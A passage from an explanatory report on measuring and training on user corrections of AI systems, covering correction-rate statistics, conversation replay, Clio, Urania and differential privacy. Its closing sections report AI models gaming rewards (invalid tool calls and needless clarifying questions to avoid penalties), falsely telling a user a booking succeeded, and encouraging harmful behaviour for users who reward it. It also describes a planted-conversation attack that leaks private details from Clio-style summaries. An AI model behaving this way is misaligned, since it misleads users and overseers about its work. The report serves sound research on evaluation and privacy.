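| Correction rate on easy tasks | 5% | 4% |
| Correction rate on hard tasks | 20% | 16% |
| Hard tasks as a share of use | 20% | 60% |
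| Overall correction rate | 8% | 11.2% |

Users correct the new model 20% less often on each kind of task, but the overall correction rate rises by 40%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Changes in correction rates can be confusing. Between the April and September releases of SWE-chat, users seemed to object more to the agents' work while keeping more of it. In the April release, users pushed back in 39% of Claude Code turns and interrupted in another 5%, for a total of 44%. In the September release, the figures were 45.7% and 4.5%, for a total of 50%. The share of agents' code that ended up in the saved project also rose, from 44.3% to 59.4%.

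The sample had changed a great deal. It grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the data fell from about 85% to 68.8% as people used more of other agents. Baumann and colleagues measure pushback only in Claude Code sessions, so the change in the mix of agents can't directly explain why pushback rose. It could be relevant to the code figures, which cover all the agents, but it probably can't explain the whole increase. If each agent's rate had stayed the same, the other agents would have needed more than 120% of their code to survive, which is impossible. (This assumes that sessions with different agents produce similar amounts of code.)

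The rise in pushback is more likely due to new users and tasks than to a change in the agents. In the September release, the rates of pushback and interruption were roughly stable over time, which would be surprising if users had become steadily less satisfied. Pushback also varies greatly by task, and reached 75% for front-end work, such as page layouts, in the April release. If users pushed back in 35% of other turns, an increase in front-end work from 10% to 27% of turns would raise the overall rate from 39% to about 46% without any change in the agents. Nobody has shown that this shift happened.

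### Making fairer comparisons

The standard way to adjust for a change in tasks is to compare both models on the same mix of tasks. In the invented example, with the old mix of 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones, the new model's correction rate is 6.4%, a fifth lower than the old model's 8%. With the new mix, the new model's rate is 11.2%, also a fifth lower than the old model's 14%.

The same method works on the SWE-chat code figures. In the April release, 59% of agents' code survived in vibe coding sessions and 38% in sessions where humans and agents both contributed. In September the figures were 65% and 56%. The overall survival rates imply that vibe coding's share of the code rose from about 29% to 38%. If that share had stayed at 29%, the overall September rate would have been 58.6% instead of 59.4%, so the growth of vibe coding explains very little of the increase in survival.

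One weakness of this adjustment is that the categories depend partly on how the session turns out. If a user keeps more of an agent's work, their session may be classified as vibe coding. Sorting sessions by the user's opening request is safer because the request comes before the model has done anything. Even then, "hard" tasks in September may be harder than "hard" tasks in April, and a new kind of task has no earlier correction rate to compare with.

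Comparing the same people on two models controls for lasting differences between users, such as how blunt they are, but not for changes in their behavior over time. Someone who has used an agent for six months has probably learned to interrupt it more often and to trust it with harder work. People who disliked the old model may also have left before the new one arrived, so the comparison leaves them out. Comparing people who use both models in the same week helps, though they may be choosing the stronger model for their hardest tasks.

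A company can solve that problem by assigning models to users at random. With enough users, the groups assigned to each model will start with similar tasks, experience and languages. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the fall from 10.8% to 10.4%, the company would need about 93,000 turns for each model. It would need more in practice, because turns by the same user tend to be alike.

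Random assignment makes the groups of users similar, but the model can still change how they react. A model that sounds more confident may lower *n*, and one that flatters people may lower *v*. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A randomized test could therefore reliably show that users correct model B less often than model A without showing whether B makes fewer errors.

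To find that out, someone has to read turns that users didn't correct. In the example at the start, users left 8,920 of the 10,000 turns uncorrected, and 280 of those were misaligned. An auditor who read a random 1,000 of them would expect about 31 to be misaligned. If the auditor also read a random 300 of the 1,080 corrected turns, they could combine the two samples to estimate *m* at about 4%, plus or minus one percentage point.

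Auditing 1,300 turns per model would usually be enough to detect a fall in *m* from 4% to 2%, whereas comparing correction rates would require 93,000. In this example, reading 1,300 random turns and ignoring corrections would work about as well. Corrections would be more useful for choosing which turns to read if users made fewer unjustified ones.

These calculations assume that the auditor is always right, which is unrealistic. An audit of this size also can't reliably measure very rare failures. If a failure occurs in one turn in 10,000, a sample of 1,300 turns will usually contain no examples of it.

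### Replaying the same conversations

A company can also compare models without using users' reactions. In Williams and colleagues' method, a new model continues real conversations, so researchers can give several models exactly the same requests. Differences in tasks or users then can't explain differences between the models. Nobody responds to the new replies, so the method estimates *m* but not *n*, *v* or *s*.

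*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could be used in place of OpenAI's private logs, which outside researchers don't have. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT use, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

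The predictions were better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old. Rates of different kinds of misbehaviour spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from very rare ones, but far too imprecise to detect a halving of *m*, since a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 turns could mean a real figure anywhere from about 1 to 110.

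WildChat is an imperfect guide to how models compare on real ChatGPT data, even though some of the errors should affect every model in the same way. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, once using WildChat and once using real ChatGPT data. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a similar test on three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less. The predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such comparisons are useful to an outsider with no better data, but they are too unreliable for a company to use when choosing between two similar models.

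Williams and colleagues report that predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat. But even recent conversations can give bad predictions if the test software differs from the live product. For example, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to such differences, and estimate that without them, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

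WildChat is least reliable for agents, the kind of AI whose corrections researchers have studied most closely. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehaviour that are most relevant to agents, including misreporting finished work and lying about tools. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns.

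To replay an agent's session, researchers also have to reproduce the files and services the agent was using, without letting an untested model damage the real ones. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on internal coding sessions at OpenAI. They gave this model a copy of the project's code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 judge that was shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without the extra information, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

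Replays also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

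A fixed set of conversations becomes outdated as people find new uses for AI. Replacing the conversations solves that problem but makes the new results incomparable with the old ones. A company that has kept a working copy of its old model can still compare it with the new model by running both on the new conversations.

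## Counting corrections without exposing conversations

Counting corrections and replaying old requests both require a person or a program to read users' conversations, and corrections are often the most sensitive part. A user who writes "No, I said my daughter takes 12 units of insulin, not 20" has to repeat a private detail to get the mistake fixed. Programmers paste in code, passwords and customer records to show an agent what it broke. People may also be angry when they correct an AI, and write things they would not want a colleague to read.

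Removing names helps protect privacy, but it can also remove evidence of the error. If a user writes "No, Anna Berg, not Anna Bergman" and software replaces both names with the same placeholder, nobody can tell what the AI got wrong. An LLM judge also usually needs the preceding request and reply, so it must be given much more of the conversation than the correction itself.

### Where the conversations come from

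Tang and colleagues used sessions that programmers had made public, so anyone can check a label against the log. But a programmer who publishes a chat may also publish a client's complaint or a colleague's name without their consent.

Other users donate their chats, as WildChat's users did. Donors can't always foresee what they will reveal, and a conversation is hard to take back once the dataset is public. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz mention in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that WildChat no longer includes several sensitive chats it once contained, but people who downloaded earlier copies may still have them.

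Users' settings and contracts determine which of an AI company's conversations researchers can analyse. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans. For Claude Code, Anthropic included only users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. This protects confidential work, but it probably also excludes many of the workplaces where an agent that ignores an order could do the most damage.

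### How Clio works

The outside groups never saw a conversation. They used Clio, a system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into short descriptions and counts:

1. Extraction. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The prompt tells Claude to leave out private information. An ordinary program works out simple facts, such as the number of turns.
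2. Clustering. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the answers that are close together.
3. Minimum sizes. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Description. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
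5. Audit. Another model rates how well each description protects privacy, from 1 (it identifies a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions that score 1 or 2.

Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something more specific. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, and 84% in a similar set about harmful subjects. People who compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

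All of these tests concern what people talked about, which is easier to identify than whether an AI ignored an instruction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the 2024 tests didn't cover them. A question about corrections involves the model's behaviour and often the user's emotions.

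Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by running the automated auditor on data from 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 descriptions, but the researchers made the private examples by adding fictional details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. Those details may be easier to detect than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

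### Asking whether users had to repeat an instruction

Suppose a researcher wants to use Clio to find out how often users have to repeat an instruction. Clio simply tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions and clusters only the open-ended ones, so the researcher could combine the two:

1. A program keeps only conversations with at least two user messages.
2. Claude answers a multiple-choice question: "Did the user give an instruction again because the assistant had not followed it?" The options are "yes", "no" and "can't tell".
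3. If the answer is "yes", Claude also describes the kind of instruction, without names or other private details. Otherwise it writes "not applicable".

If 150,000 of 250,000 conversations pass the first step and Claude answers "yes" for 4,500 of those, the rate is 3% of the conversations where a repeat was possible, or 1.8% of all conversations. Clio might report that users had asked again for shorter answers in 1,100 of the 4,500. With a minimum group size of 50, the researcher would not see a group of 12 users who had repeatedly told Claude to stop changing a legal document.

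The "no" option is essential. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so the researcher should take the 3% from the multiple-choice answers and use the groups only to interpret it.

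The researcher can't read any of the 4,500 conversations, so they can't check whether the user really repeated an instruction or the software failed to deliver it the first time. In the pilot, Anthropic had researchers try their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

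The Stanford group's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examines something close to the question about repeated instructions, namely what friction people encounter when they work with Claude. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the study found friction in 49.7% of conversations. The study attributed 38.6% of those cases to the model, 19.4% to the user and 42% to both, typically when a vague request led to a misunderstanding that caused further errors. Here too, Claude made the judgements, and the accuracy tests from 2024 don't cover them.

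### Can private details leak out?

Clio relies on language models to recognize and remove private information, and nobody can prove that they always will. Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get past its protections. They built their own copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations plus an artificial chat about a patient. The attacker, who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations designed to join the patient's chat in the same group and to steer the group's description towards revealing the illness. The planted conversations also made the group large enough to meet the minimum size.

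When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the illness for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from age, gender and symptom alone. The attack did better against other companies' models, reaching 81% with Alibaba's Qwen. In another test, where the attacker knew more symptoms, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 descriptions across the four model families. The automated auditor flagged none of these descriptions and gave more than half of them its top privacy score, often because they contained no names or places.

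The attack also worked on coding chats. Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret key that gives access to an online service, and recovered the key from 56 of them. The requests told the AI to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made a leak more likely. Still, programmers paste keys into chats, and a correction such as "you used the wrong key" may well include one.

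The attack gets much harder as the number of conversations grows. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is convincing while the company works with three groups it already knows, but the argument will weaken if many more researchers take part.

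Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results of the pilot. The researchers couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. They worked from the finished descriptions, so their audit didn't test what planted conversations could do.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy doesn't depend on a model recognizing private details. It limits how much any one person's data can change what a company publishes. Compare two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular user. For any set of possible results, the definition requires that

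probability with the user ≤ e^ε × probability without the user

and the same with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain user's correction is in the data. At ε = 1, the published result can make them at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.1, it can make them at most 52.5% sure. (Many practical systems also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the limit fails.)

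To publish a private count, the company first limits each user to one event, so that adding or removing a user changes the count by at most 1. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. The table shows the effect on a large count and a small one:

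| True count | ε | Range of 95% of published counts | Chance of publishing zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,997 to 2,003 | Practically none |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,970 to 2,030 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 | 0 to 6 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −27 to 33 | 37% |

The noise hardly matters for the count of 2,000, where the judge's mistakes are a much bigger problem. The result for the count of 3 is nearly useless at ε = 0.1, because the company would still publish 3 or more 37% of the time if the true count were zero.

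Limiting each user to one event also turns the number into a count of users who corrected the AI, so someone who told an agent to stop 30 times counts once. The company could allow up to 10 events per user, but it would then need 10 times as much noise to give the same privacy protection.

Each new publication weakens the privacy guarantee. If a company publishes a monthly count at ε = 1, the total ε for a user who appears every month is 12 after a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, it would have to use ε = 1/12 each month, which gives noise with a standard deviation of about 17. A public chart of correction rates updated daily would therefore need either very large counts or weak privacy.

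### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Written summaries are harder to protect than counts because a single word can identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues said it was difficult to apply differential privacy to Clio because its descriptions contain so much text. Six months later, in *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) found a way to do it for a similar system by keeping conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions.

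Urania uses a noisy method to choose the centres of its groups of conversations, adds noise to each group's size, and drops groups that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model describes each group using only the most common keywords, so it can't quote a user's angry message.

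This protection reduces the number of topics found. Liu, Cohen and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS and compared its results with those of a simplified copy of Clio. Without the privacy noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics the copy found. It covered 72% at the weakest privacy setting they tested and only 8% at the strongest, where the number of groups also fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Even the strongest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. Its ε values add up to about 5 across all the steps, which means a 50% suspicion could rise to 99% in the worst case. The total for the weakest setting is about 17. The guarantee also covers only individual conversations, not everything one person has written, so someone who uses a chatbot every day has less protection than someone who uses it once.

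Urania's descriptions can also leave out the point of a conversation. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio described the group as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An LLM judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the judge to notice the missing detail. A list of 200 keywords drawn from common topics probably wouldn't include anything like "ignored an order to stop", so Urania could easily describe the topic of a correction without showing that the user was correcting the assistant.

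Some evidence suggests that Urania leaks less in practice. Liu, Cohen and colleagues tried to detect from the descriptions whether a dataset of 100 artificial conversations included one about health. Their detector scored 0.53 with Urania and 0.58 with the copy of Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence because, with 200 runs, chance could easily move either score by 0.08. The attack in *CLIOPATRA* is a better test. When it returned an illness, the answer was always correct against Clio but correct only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania at ε = 25, depending on the model. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. One of the attack's designers, Kairouz, also worked on Urania, but the mathematics gives reason to expect this result.

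Google now uses Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people ask Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images. Urania is probably a good fit here because the aim is to find popular uses.

### Rare events

The failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in any of these results. Suppose an agent keeps deleting files after the user tells it to stop in one conversation out of 100,000. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain two or three such cases. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users in its study of how people use ChatGPT. A rule like that would hide these cases. Anthropic sometimes merges groups that are too small, so the deletions might instead end up in a larger group about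 managing files.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, even very consequential ones. After the Imperial audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially, which would make users harder to identify but would also hide more of the rare failures.

One answer is to let a few people see more. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum sizes and the privacy audit. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorized staff can see them. Anthropic discovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines this way. Staff could use the same arrangement to find two or three cases of an agent deleting files, then read the logs to see whether the order to stop reached the model.

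But Anthropic designed this system to catch users who break its rules, and someone who swears at an agent for deleting their files has done nothing wrong. Anthropic tells users that its employees have no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio to study broad patterns. A company that wants to read such conversations to find its model's mistakes should say so clearly, or ask users for permission when the failure happens.

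The company could also analyse more conversations. Ten million would contain about 100 cases of the deletion failure, and analysing them would cost about $4,900 at Clio's 2024 prices. A company with a smaller product could wait for cases to build up, but at three a month it would need almost three years to reach 100, and it would probably have replaced the model by then. Analysing more conversations also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms in ten million. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find the 100 real cases, so the company would need the restricted review as well.

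A company can also choose its categories in advance. When a system finds categories in the data, a category's name can itself reveal something about a user, so the system has to hide small categories. If a company announces beforehand that it will report how many users had an agent ignore an order to stop, the category's name reveals nothing about any user. The company can then publish even a very small count, as long as it adds noise. If it publishes 3 at ε = 1, the true number is very probably between 0 and 6, which is enough to rule out hundreds of cases.

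The noise is needed because readers can sometimes work out a hidden number. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company hides the last category, readers can tell that it contains one conversation.

Categories chosen in advance will miss failures that nobody expected. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines categories discovered in the data with others that a model suggests from general knowledge. In the paper's evaluation, an AI agent answered factual questions about WildChat using only each method's published results. At ε = 1, the agent got 63% right with SHIP, 45% with a simpler method that only discovers categories, 35% with one that fixes them in advance, and 6% with Urania. The comparison with Urania favours SHIP because SHIP is designed to answer specific questions, whereas Urania is designed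 for open-ended exploration. SHIP did slightly worse at ε = 10, where there was less noise, so noise is probably not its main source of error.

SHIP handles sequences poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked which topics a conversation had covered and in what order, it lost most of the longer sequences because each one was too rare to be kept as a category. A repeated correction is also a sequence, so a researcher should have the judge reduce it to a "yes" or "no" before any noise is added.

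Categories fixed in advance seem the best way to track serious failures that a company already knows about. Discovering new ones probably requires letting a few trusted people read conversations.

### What outsiders can check

The three research teams in Anthropic's pilot chose their own questions and could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic ran the analysis and reviewed every group description before sharing it. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid showing how people had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also published the results it had given them, so anyone can check the teams' calculations and disagree with their interpretation.

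Nobody outside the company can check whether Claude correctly answered a question about a particular conversation, or whether the sample was random. The Imperial team audited only privacy. The lack of outside checks on accuracy is a serious gap for a measure of misalignment, because a Claude model is judging how well Claude models behaved. Outsiders can have several companies' models answer the same questions about WildChat conversations and compare the answers with human labels. That would show which questions are badly worded, but a judge's error rates on WildChat may be quite different from its error rates on recent work with agents.

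Google is trying to make part of the process verifiable. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that processes data inside trusted execution environments, a kind of secure hardware. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) explains that a language model labels the data inside the hardware and that differential privacy protects the totals by adding noise. The hardware lets outsiders verify how Google processes the data, including that only the noisy totals come out.

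They would still have to trust the labels. Slides from Tandon's talk, published by USENIX, show that Google's current workloads use a 4-billion-parameter version of its Gemma 3 model and process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Larger models are too slow and need too much memory. Baumann and colleagues' judge was more than twice as large and still identified pushback correctly only 79% of the time. A system of this kind could therefore provably protect users' privacy but produce a badly inaccurate correction rate.

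To check a published rate, outsiders would need to read some of the conversations behind it. About 1,300 random turns can be enough for a rough estimate of how often a model is misaligned, so a few inspectors could read them inside the company, under a confidentiality agreement and with the users' permission, and publish only the error rates.

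## Training on corrections and its effect on the measure

AI companies can train their next model on user corrections so that it repeats fewer of the mistakes people objected to. But a model trained to avoid corrections may learn to do so without making fewer mistakes. The correction rate would then be a worse guide to its behaviour than before.

### Turning a correction into training data

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Researchers can turn this objection into training data in several ways:

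| Form | What goes into training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative label | "YES, water is wet", marked as a bad reply | Makes such replies less likely, without showing a better one |
| Preference pair | "YES", marked as better than "YES, water is wet" | Makes the first reply more likely relative to the second |
| Rewritten target | The original request, followed by "YES" | Teaches the model to imitate the new reply |

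For the last two, somebody has to supply the better reply. Usually a language model writes it after reading the complaint, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which had mixed results. *DRIFT* (2025) describes another way to build a preference pair, in which the model in training answers the request again and the new answer counts as the better one. The user never sees that answer, so it may repeat the mistake. (TellOnce, by contrast, turns corrections into rules for the agent and leaves the model itself unchanged.)

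Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method needs no label or rewrite. They run the model on its original reply twice, once with only the request and once with the user's objection added. For each word, the training signal is

log (probability with the objection / probability without it)

Suppose the model gives a comma after "YES" a 60% probability, but only 3% when the objection is in its context. The comma's signal is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, which pushes strongly against continuing after "YES". If "YES" itself is equally likely with or without the objection, its signal is zero and training does not push it up or down.

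After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on that test, but its score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

All these methods depend on choosing the right corrections. A model trained on the correction in the earlier vegan pasta example might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

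### Early experiments

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot chatbot had sent to the public. They trained classifiers to predict how people would respond to a message, for example whether they would write back or sound joyful. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and a classifier chose the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled their tone:

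| Replies chosen so that the user would | Wins minus losses against usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (BlenderBot's usual replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Write back | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Write at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| Sound joyful, in at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that would prolong the conversation raised the share that were controversial or unfriendly from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because people answer when provoked. Choosing for joy lowered it to 8.5%. Judging from the percentages, each figure seems to be based on about 200 replies. If so, the increase could be chance, but the decrease probably isn't. Prolonging the conversation is also a strange thing to reward, because a user who writes back to correct a mistake prolongs it too.

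Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, used people's reactions more directly. In their game, a person described three to five of ten abstract shapes, and a model had to select them. After each round of games, a copy of the original model classified what players wrote after each move as positive or negative feedback. The researchers prompted it to "lean towards negative if it sounds neutral". They then retrained the playing model and ran new games.

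Over six rounds, the best version's success rate rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the untrained model at the end, it won only 33% of its games, so the improvement didn't come from players describing shapes better. The best version trained only on moves that had received positive feedback. Versions that also used negative feedback did worse, probably because "not that one" rules out one choice but gives little information about which is right.

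The prompt's bias toward negative labels suited this kind of training. The best version ignored every move with a negative label, so it lost only one example each time a neutral message was mislabeled as a complaint. But a researcher who used the same prompt to measure a correction rate would count neutral messages as complaints.

As the model improved, players asked it less often to try again or start over. In this case, the drop in requests reflected better performance, which the researchers could confirm because every game had a right answer.

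### Learning from everyday conversations

Ordinary chats have no set of correct answers to check against, so later researchers have had to decide which user reactions to trust. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, and it classed 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts that gave the model some feedback. The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite the criticized replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to its original replies. Its score on a test based on real users' requests rose by 2.5 points when they used all the pairs of replies, and by 23.4 points when they filtered out the poor pairs.

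One filter uses a reward model, a model trained to score replies, and drops any rewrite that scores lower than the original. This removes a lot of bad feedback, but it may also remove corrections that only the user could have supplied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges often fail to recognize such fixes, even though Qwen3-8B repaired 78% of the errors the researchers had planted when it had feedback, compared with 43% without it.

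Some kinds of bad feedback do a lot of damage in training even when they are rare. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, each graded from 1 to 4 according to the user's reaction. In 572 cases, the user had objected to a correct refusal, and the researchers fixed those labels. Without those fixes, the reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on tests where it should prefer a refusal and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless requests, as one would expect if it had learned to give refusals low scores in general. The 572 cases are about 0.3% of the data, too few to noticeably change a correction rate.

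Other researchers look for reactions that users never put into words. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts collected 1,336 questions that 59 paid workers asked chatbots. As the workers read the answers, the researchers recorded their mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. When two answers appeared side by side, a reward model given only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time. One that used mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time.

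The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers used all their data, including the test cases, to pick the 50 most useful features. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. The researchers also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. On a ten-point scale, the models' replies improved by 0.35 points with mouse data and by 0.12 with text alone.

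Mouse data might expose some failures that users don't complain about, since it can show when someone stops reading an answer halfway. But it doesn't show what was wrong with the answer, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track people without their consent.

### Products that train on their users

Meta has tested this kind of training in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people give to about one in 1,000 of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the prediction had in training. When they randomly assigned users to the versions, the one trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the one trained with none, but its helpfulness score fell by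 16%.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart to a friendly closing message, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one example from the study, the chatbot answers a user's greeting with a farewell. Although a heart isn't a correction, a habit of ending conversations would also reduce corrections, because users who leave don't stay to write them.

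The coding company Cursor continuously trains its Composer model on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company releases a version of the model, converts users' behaviour into rewards and retrains the model, which can produce a new version in about five hours. In tests with users, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have improved users' mood by itself.

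The training also rewarded two kinds of evasion. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

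Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt to cheat acts as a bug report. That is fair when the code plainly doesn't work. But the needless questions showed up in the editing rate, and a company that looked only at dissatisfied messages might have mistaken the change for progress.

A model can also improve by doing less. Cursor used similar training for Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and have fewer bad ones to dismiss.

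### Fewer corrections without fewer failures

In the earlier example where users corrected 10.8% of turns, training that eliminated every misaligned turn would lower the rate only to 10%. Making users a tenth less likely to object for other reasons would lower it slightly more. Training could therefore lower the correction rate as much by making the model more charming as by eliminating misaligned turns.

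A model trained on user corrections could also learn to hide its failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

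In another setting, users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to recognize those users and encourage it, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked in some settings, but in others the trained model became more subtly manipulative.

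The simulated users were language models, and their instructions largely determined what they would reward. Real people may be harder to please. But in the booking example, even a user who isn't gullible could give positive feedback before finding out that there is no ticket.

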